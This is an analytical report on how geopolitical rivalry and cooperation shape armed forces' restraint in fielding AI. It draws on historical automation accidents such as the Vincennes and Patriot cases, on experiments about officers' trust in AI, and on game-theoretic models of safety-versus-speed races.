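# How geopolitical tension and cooperation affect military restraint in adopting AI

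## What is military restraint in adopting AI, and how could world politics change it?

Military restraint in adopting artificial intelligence (AI) means that an armed force delays, limits, tests further or forgoes an AI capability that it could field, because of the risks. Armed forces have faced similar choices over submarines, poison gas and nuclear weapons. Unlike those weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likens it to the computer or the internal combustion engine rather than to missiles or aircraft. It is much harder for an intelligence service to count a rival's algorithms, or learn how carefully they were tested, than to count its ships.

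World politics can affect military restraint because a defence ministry that holds an AI system back for another year of tests has to consider what its rivals will do in that time. A war, a sudden confrontation or an agreement could each change what those rivals do.

### What armed forces use AI for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, includes weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The stakes vary greatly among these uses, and it helps to separate three kinds when discussing restraint.

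The least dangerous military use of AI is in administration. A personnel office might use an algorithm to rank candidates for promotion. A bad ranking can damage a career, but it doesn't kill anyone, and an appeal can correct it.

A decision-support system sorts information or proposes targets or actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, a program might search surveillance data for signs that a neighbouring country is preparing to attack, and alert an officer. The officer's real control over the decision depends on how much time and information they have to check the alert.

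Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The standard example is a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervisor. The ICRC warns that the constraints on where and against what they may be used are loosening. The person who activates the weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in a 2026 guide to the debate. A News also explained that a remotely piloted drone need not be an autonomous weapon, because the pilot may make every decision about force, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

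### What can go wrong

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and can fail badly when conditions differ from those examples. Little training data exists for the events that matter most in war. For instance, no one has a large data set of nuclear attacks to train an early-warning system. CNAS made this point in 2021, and although AI models have become far more capable since then, the data is still missing. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, argues in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that sharper geopolitical competition makes armed forces more likely to deploy AI in complex settings that do not suit it.

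Operators can make such errors worse by trusting the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Early-warning systems without AI have repeatedly raised false alarms, and in those cases a sceptical human was the safeguard. An officer who has watched a program get a thousand routine cases right may be less sceptical about the next one.

Civilians bear much of the harm when militaries adopt AI without restraint. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries that users of autonomous weapons have difficulty predicting and limiting the weapons' effects, which makes those duties hard to meet.

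The remaining danger is escalation. Some American writers use the word "hyperwar", and some Chinese writers speak of a battlefield "singularity", for fighting that moves faster than people can follow. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale in stock markets, where trading programs that react to one another in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with automatic halts, but *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) points out that states have no regulator above them who could impose such a halt in war.

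Slower encounters also carry risks. Soldiers on a contested border can work with an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". CNAS wrote in 2021 that no machine could interpret guidance that broad. That claim now seems dated because language models can parse such an order, though parsing it is much easier than applying it reliably in a standoff. CNAS also noted that a commander who loses the communication link to an autonomous vehicle cannot call it back when the politics change, and this point holds up better. Human forces have had the same problem. Troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news travelled too slowly.

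### Restraint and its five forms

Other writers define restraint differently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as a credible promise by the United States not to use very powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. A government could keep that promise and still give its troops badly tested targeting software. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on the history of abandoned technologies, reserves the term for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely and does not count delay. The wider sense is more useful for armed forces, because permanent renunciation is only one way they can act on a risk. Restraint in this wider sense takes five forms, each of which leaves some trace an outsider could look for.

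| Form | What the armed force does | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Forgoing | Decides against a system that it could have | A programme that ends for a stated safety or legal reason, with no quiet replacement |
| Delaying | Postpones fielding until it has solved a known problem | A later date tied to a specific condition |
| Limiting use | Fields the system only against certain targets, or in certain places | Rules of engagement, geographic boundaries, time limits |
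| Requiring human control | Keeps a person able to understand, authorise and stop each use of force | Time that operators have to decide, and a working means of switching the system off |
| Demanding more testing | Checks the system further in realistic conditions | Test budgets and staff, and systems that fail and go back |

The ICRC (2022) lists possible restrictions on autonomous weapons that are concrete examples of the third and fourth forms of restraint. A state could use the weapons only against objects that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and keep them out of places where civilians are present. It could also require effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

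Human control is the most contested of the five forms of restraint, because states disagree on how much of it they are obliged to keep. An officer's signature on a strike order is weak evidence of human control if the officer had only ten seconds to read the order. Testing and evaluation means checking, before and after a system is fielded, that it works as intended in realistic conditions. It is less controversial than human control but easier to cut. Strengthening one form of restraint can also weaken another. A ministry that tests a weapon more thoroughly may then feel entitled to use it in more places, so an increase in one form does not show that overall restraint has increased.

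Much of the delay in military AI comes from a lack of money, skill or suitable contracts, so slow adoption alone doesn't show restraint. The US Defense Department, for example, has had trouble obtaining AI from commercial firms. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a dissertation, examines the barriers, most of which are in the legal frameworks for procurement. Delay counts as restraint only if the armed force would still choose not to field the system once it had the money and the contract. Restraint is harder to identify when a system is unreliable, because a commander who turns down an erratic weapon may be thinking of civilians or only of winning, and the decision looks the same either way.

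### The language of rivalry and agreement

The theory behind most of this subject is the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The best-known account is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up competing and at war.

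Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memorandum that weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no change in its position. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis noticed that it left out the case in which neither side built. Armed forces can reason about AI in the same way, comparing "we field it" with "only they field it" and leaving out "nobody fields it yet". Jervis also argued that the security dilemma weakens when defence has the advantage over attack and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. Software often doesn't meet the second condition, because a program that speeds up the tracking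 of incoming aircraft could also serve an attacker.

In an arms race, each side expands or speeds up its weapons programmes in response to the other. Michael Wallace set a stricter standard in 1979, requiring military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, against a historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent, and the growth to be driven by the rivalry itself rather than by domestic forces. The ICRC says that an arms race in military AI is under way, but *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* denies it.

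A crisis is a confrontation short of war in which leaders see a high risk of fighting and have little time to respond. This definition follows Brecher and Wilkenfeld's (2007) data set, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, in which a crisis is defined by three perceptions among a state's top decision-makers: a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Because the definition depends on what leaders believe, the same incident can be a crisis for one government and not for another.

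Arms control means agreed limits between states on developing, holding or using weapons. A confidence-building measure reduces misjudgement without limiting weapons. Examples include notifications, exchanges of information and hotlines, such as the one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is law. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) describe how norms commonly develop. Someone proposes the norm, a critical number of important states accept it and others follow, and eventually it becomes part of how states see their own interests. They also describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm for the sake of its reputation without changing its behaviour. Both diplomats and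 military bodies make norms. Military bodies, meaning armed services, defence ministries, alliances and their legal, testing and standards offices, write many of the working rules, while governments in Geneva continue to negotiate over whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty.

### Four conditions to compare

In peacetime, armed forces have time to test AI systems, but rivalry gives them a reason to hurry. The fear is that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side shortens its tests because it expects the other to do so. However, armed forces have their own strong interest in having equipment that works.

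War makes delay more dangerous, because soldiers may die without a system that is still being tested. CNAS judges that the pressure to field new technology has historically been highest just before and during wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, reason that time pressure and scarce resources favour hasty deployment. They call this path plausible but highly conditional, because it depends on how much speed and capability armed forces would really lose by making systems safe, and on whether that loss outweighs their preference for reliable and predictable systems.

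In a crisis, leaders may have only hours or minutes to decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten that time further. This could strengthen or weaken restraint, since leaders may reduce the role of machines if they fear an accidental war, or expand it if they fear a first strike.

Cooperation should help restraint, but Jervis's analysis suggests that cooperation depends on the stakes. States cooperate more readily when being cheated would do them little harm, when mutual cooperation benefits them greatly and when each expects the other to keep its side. If a rival could gain a decisive lead by secretly skipping its tests, being cheated would do serious harm. The four conditions also overlap. For example, the superpowers set up their hotline during the Cold War.

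### Why cause is hard to establish

If a defence ministry loosens its rules on AI while relations with a rival are getting worse, the rivalry may well not be the cause, even though it is the obvious explanation.

Military restraint is hard to study partly because of secrecy. Public information often does not establish how far people took part in a given attack, let alone why a ministry dropped a test. Restraint is especially hard to see because a weapon that never entered service leaves few public records. Spending figures are of limited help. Bloomberg Government put US defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the department's budget, but could only estimate it crudely because AI is part of so many other programmes. The Center for European Policy Analysis warns in *AI and Arms Races* that there are so many statistics on the AI "race",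 and so little agreement on which of them matter, that a clever selection can support any story.

Official explanations need the same caution. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the integration of AI into various military systems on the ground that "speed wins", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. His words are good evidence of what the leadership wants, but weaker evidence of its reasons or of what testing offices then do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American politicians and AI firms invoke a race with China to argue against regulation at home, so a geopolitical reason may be sincere, convenient or both.

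Militaries can also rush for reasons unrelated to a rival. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, the US programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. Government investigators blamed schedule pressures, and the programme manager spoke of a funding deadline. If the same thing had happened with an AI system in 2026, many observers would have blamed competition with China.

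Even with perfect information, analysts would still have few cases to study, and several things change at once in each. Between one version of a rule and the next, a new government may take office and the technology may improve, so a ministry may permit what it used to forbid simply because the software now works better. Kempkey and colleagues note a related problem in their own model. When a single factor, such as the spread of AI capabilities, drives several causal paths, an analyst who adds the paths together counts that factor more than once.

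A claim that geopolitics changed military restraint is stronger when the change in behaviour closely follows the political event, when officials cite the rival as the reason in internal documents, and when the rules for similar systems unaffected by the rivalry stayed the same. Few cases in military AI offer all three kinds of evidence.

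## Are militaries cautious about new technology by default?

A claim that a rivalry or war loosened a military's restraint depends on how that military treats risky technology in ordinary times. The common view is that armed forces adopt new technology reluctantly, and there is good evidence for it. Some writers even hope that this caution could raise civilian standards for AI. It is less clear that the caution has made military systems safe, because American forces have fielded automated systems with faults that engineers, testers or users already knew about.

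### Reasons to expect caution

Commanders plan around what their equipment will do, so they may value an erratic system less than a weaker but predictable one. Troops whose lives depend on the equipment tend to agree. *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article on American officers and AI, cites 2017 research by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that troops who call in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding.

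Some military resistance to new technology has less to do with risk. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that military organisations are most conservative when a new technology threatens their existing cultures and missions. For example, a pilot who opposes pilotless aircraft may be worried about harm to civilians or about whether pilots will still be needed.

The law also imposes a formal check on new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while the state is still studying or developing the weapon. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewing a targeting algorithm properly would require testing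 it, because lawyers would need to know how often it mistakes civilians for combatants and under what conditions.

Article 36 has gaps, however. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewing one version of a program may be little help in assessing the next. A lawful weapon can still kill the wrong people because of a software fault.

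Slow procurement is the most visible obstacle to rapid adoption. In *AI Is Already at War*, Michèle Flournoy (2023) writes that most of the Pentagon's buyers are highly risk averse because they learned the job by buying submarines, missiles and jets, which requires holding contractors to rigid specifications, costs and schedules. Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, wants faster adoption and discloses that she has advised companies that sell AI to the military. But people with different interests also describe slow adoption. Caspers, in a study of the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomy, calls adoption "sluggish" and argues that policy pressure and money alone cannot fix it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Pentagon had only limited experience of moving programmes onto its newer pathway for buying software.

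This kind of risk aversion is mostly about contracts and offers little protection against dangerous products. Flournoy also wrote that the Pentagon had yet to build the testing processes it needed to make sure AI in military systems was safe, so in 2023 it was both slow and short of tests. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, treated the delay itself as a danger because it leaves troops without tools they need.

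### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then one of the most advanced combat systems in the world, which tracked aircraft automatically and helped the crew match weapons to targets. The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added a long endorsement to the report.

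The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. The flight was 27 minutes behind schedule and heading straight towards the ship.

A crew member then checked the aircraft's identification signal. The airliner was sending a signal consistent with a civilian flight, but his console also registered a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had most likely left the equipment aimed at the airfield, since it did not follow aircraft automatically, and picked up another plane's signal. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre objected. The ship sent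 repeated warnings on military and international emergency frequencies and got no answer.

The last error concerned the aircraft's altitude. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, when it was climbing. Investigators estimated that the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

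The crew misread or mislaid accurate data from Aegis about the plane's height, but they did not overrule a correct identification. Because the data was accurate, some writers treat the case as one of people ignoring a good machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. But Crowe wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

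How they came to do so is still uncertain. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software and military accidents, reports one reconstruction in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked for the old number would have seen a plane descending. Alternatively, somebody may have misread the decreasing distance as decreasing altitude.

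Either mistake would have been harder to make with a better display. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s for its manufacturer, RCA, told Ding that he had asked for an indicator that would show this and ended up screaming at his boss about it. In August 1988 Crowe recommended that the Navy look into adding one.

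Testing had not exposed the problem. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, was already examining the Aegis tests before the shootdown. Three weeks after it, the office reported that crews could often predict the direction, timing and type of a simulated attack. This is better evidence than most of what came later, because the auditors gathered it without knowing that the shootdown would happen.

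Crowe's own conclusions warrant more caution. He held Iran principally responsible, found no culpable conduct on the ship and doubted that the altitude error had been decisive. He had also given the first public account of the incident, and Fogarty's findings contradicted it on the plane's speed, altitude and flight path, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

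### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army uses against missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, by Ding's count a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had failed to recognise the Tornado as friendly and had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and accepted the classification. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and destroyed the battery, without casualties. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Several Patriot radars working close together had been following the same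 aircraft, and their pulses produced false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles.

The Vincennes crew had acted contrary to accurate data. The Patriot crews, by contrast, were relatively inexperienced and relied heavily on automated outputs that were wrong, which is the automation bias that critics of military AI fear.

The Army could have foreseen much of this. Operational tests had shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. The system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in training exercises, and allied pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed the incidents in 2005, wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the problem had never received a robust fix.

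### Are such accidents inevitable?

Two theories of organisational safety dominate the study of these accidents. Normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, and a tightly coupled system has so little slack that a small fault spreads before anyone can step in. No organisation can fully meet the demands of both, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and so calls for central control, while complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot, who understand what is going wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

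High-reliability theory gives more reason for optimism. It grew partly out of studies of American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, whose crews operate hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. Researchers credit habits such as deferring to the most experienced person regardless of rank, studying small failures, and shifting authority up or down as the situation demands. However, many of these studies looked at operations outside combat, where fewer goals competed with safety.

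Each theory explains part of the record. The reassigned track number on the Vincennes, if it happened, and the false tracks in Iraq are the sort of odd interactions Perrow had in mind. High-reliability theorists can point to the inexperience of the Patriot crews, or the tactical officer on the Vincennes who, according to a colleague, used his screen as a place for sticky notes.

Ding argues that both theories start too late because they cover only what happens after a force fields a system. He traces the accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Under the "waterfall" model, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the product in sequence, and the people who will use it have little say until the end. As a result, confusing displays survive, developers fail to imagine how the system will be used, and the faults testers find are by then too expensive to fix.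 Developers had already failed to foresee how the Patriot would be used in 1991, when one failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer had a timing error that grew worse the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to leave the computer on for so long.

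His third accident shows that distrust can also be dangerous. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain did not fully understand the ship's automated navigation system and was used to running it in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to the touch screens it had installed.

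For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit. When there were more flights than the software could handle, engineers who were in constant contact with its users fixed the problem within 12 hours.

The three theories lead to different expectations for military AI, and they recommend different kinds of restraint.

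| Theory | Where accidents come from | What to expect from military AI | Most useful restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Complex parts that interact faster than people can react | Some serious accidents however good the training, and more as systems are linked together | Forgoing or limiting the most tightly coupled uses |
| High reliability | Organisations without experience or a habit of learning from errors | Few accidents where crews know a system well, more where it changes faster than they can learn it | Delay until crews are ready, and human control |
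| Ding's theory | Decisions by buyers and contractors years before use | Old faults in new software, unless users help to design it | Earlier testing with the people who will use the system |

Ding's account fits the documents well, particularly on the Patriot, where a known fault went uncorrected for years. A wider set of cases would make it stronger, since all four are American. He chose the three accidents because they illustrate the two older theories well, which makes them a hard test of his own, but they cannot show how many waterfall systems have run for decades without killing anyone. The fourth case, Kabul, was a single 17-day operation in which a software failure might have sent a plane to the wrong airport but would not have fired a missile. Ding doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command and control.

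If he is broadly right, faster adoption is not necessarily less safe. A defence ministry in a hurry could involve users earlier and release software in small steps, which might make the process both faster and safer, or it could keep the old process and cut the tests at the end.

Military investigators have rarely examined the role of software developers in accidents. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the official report on the Vincennes and none to the contractor RCA. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody responsible for the software faced consequences.

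### How much do officers trust AI?

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran an experiment in October 2023 with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. According to his Modern War Institute article, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. They were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military as a whole.

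Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Trust also rose with precision, from 0.59 at the lowest level to 0.70 at the highest. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest, and averaged 0.47 at the highest level. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. These officers clearly preferred restrained systems, but their average rating of even fully autonomous systems was more trusting than neutral.

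Lushenko expected officers to trust an AI system more if China or Russia had also adopted it, but he found no such effect. Some officers commented that adoption by an adversary made them less confident, because China might have developed countermeasures. These results count against the idea that officers relax their standards once a rival has the technology, but only mildly, because a sample of this size could miss a small effect. Every description was also set in a war with a peer, so the experiment had no comparison case without rivalry.

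Younger military personnel may be less demanding of AI. Lushenko repeated the experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

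People's stated trust in a machine may differ from how they use its advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point responded to advice. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022.

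In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they heard that testing was still under way. The public barely responded to that information. If officers behave similarly, honestly reported test results would make them more careful with weak systems.

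Kahn and colleagues cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They were correct 77 per cent of the time in practice, while the public were correct 52 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The gap in following bad advice remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but people who can recognise the aircraft need advice less.

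The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which they read as distrust. That figure is doubtful. Their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds the AI probably just confirmed a correct answer, which the cadet had no reason to change.

None of these experiments put anyone under fire, and an officer's doubts do not always decide what a force uses. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they distrust, and called this a serious problem. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could instruct soldiers to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The Army likewise fielded an early Patriot interface that John Hawley, an Army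 psychologist, had found very prone to error in user tests. He said an insect could land on it and change the settings, but the Army had already paid for it, and soldiers had to use it.

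## When would rivals knowingly field unsafe technology?

The Vincennes and Patriot accidents came from faults that armed forces had overlooked or left unfixed, and competition with a rival played no obvious part in either. Another worry is that a government might knowingly field an unsafe system because it fears that a rival will field similar technology first. Scholars study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theoretic model can show the conditions under which a rational government would have a reason to do this, but it is not evidence that governments actually behave this way.

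### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Many later papers extend their model, which they note could also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team starts with a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's chance of success equals its safety level, and failure is a disaster for everyone. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never field anything.

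The model also includes a measure of how much the teams mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an e of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

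Suppose there are two rivals, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a lead of d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the laggard can expect (1 − e) × s.
- It can overtake. To beat the leader's score, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins and can expect a payoff of just under s − d.

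Overtaking pays if s − d is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > d ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake:

s = the smaller of 1 and (d ÷ e)

If the leader chose less safety than this, it would run extra risk for nothing. If it chose more, the laggard would overtake it. For a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

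| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff from accepting defeat | Laggard's payoff from overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | just under 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | just under 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | just under 0.8 |

The leader is ahead by the same amount in every row, and the laggard always loses. Only the enmity changes, and this takes the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to zero. The formula also implies that two equally capable rivals would take no precautions if there were any enmity between them.

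Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when they know least about capability. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero when neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know both. A team has a strong reason to skimp on safety if it knows its rival is close behind, but without any information about capability it can't tell whether skimping would help.

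### When does a laggard gamble?

The basic model leaves out the option of waiting. A defence ministry can often hold a system back for a year to learn how to make it safer, but it risks its rival fielding something first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this choice.

In the model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait or field any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More capable versions are more likely to win, but the state understands them less, so they are more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can field it without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1, so both states would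 rather lose than suffer a disaster.

If a leader is at level 2 and a laggard is at level 1, the laggard knowingly fields unsafe technology only when enmity is high and its less advanced version still has a decent chance of winning. A bitter enemy waits if its technology has little chance of winning, and so does a capable state that could live with losing. In these cases, the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up, because both states then have something worth fielding. If the rivals are both bitter and capable, however, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

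So for bitter rivals, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The results differ because in Stafford and colleagues' newer model, a laggard can win by luck while still behind, and waiting makes the technology safer. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that other countries should help a laggard catch up, since reducing enmity may work better, and more enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

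Their other main result is that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and the modest version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state fields it. What the states do depends on the risk of the most capable version:

- Above about 20 per cent, both states wait while one is ahead, and they field only the modest version if they draw level.
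- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits, and the states field their most capable versions only if they draw level.
- Below about 17 per cent, both states always field the most capable version they have.

Cutting that risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make each use safer but the race as a whole more dangerous, an effect economists call risk compensation. Once the states are fielding their most capable versions, however, any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk. Bitter enemies are more likely to have reached that point, so safety research helps more reliably when enmity is high.

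Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons, and suggest that partial advances in safety could persuade governments to field weapons that still carry substantial risks. The West Point experiment offers weak support among individuals, since the cadets deferred more to an adviser they believed had been extensively tested. Nobody has shown the same effect in a government's decision to field a weapon.

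### Does it help to know the rival's strength?

Whoever has the higher score in the Armstrong model wins for certain, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. In their version, a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning depends on how far its performance exceeds the rival's:

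chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, performance doesn't matter and each side has an even chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.2 raises that chance to 55 per cent when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and (d ÷ e), so the formula above is a special case of this model.

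Rivals generally take more risks when cutting corners would do more to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states are more careful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work. They point to nuclear physicists, who were still publishing major findings in open journals around 1940 but took greater risks once a bomb looked achievable.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that can see each other's strength may compete less hard if they find they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they find they are close. Corner-cutting dominates in very decisive races, which makes openness more dangerous than secrecy, while openness is safer in less decisive races. In the main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at an m of about 6. This qualifies the finding by Armstrong and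 colleagues that full information is the most dangerous case when enmity is at its highest.

The result has a practical use because confidence-building measures often involve exchanging information. A government that reveals how good its targeting software is might provoke a close rival. We can learn little from these models about the effect of revealing how it tests that software, because they include only information about capability.

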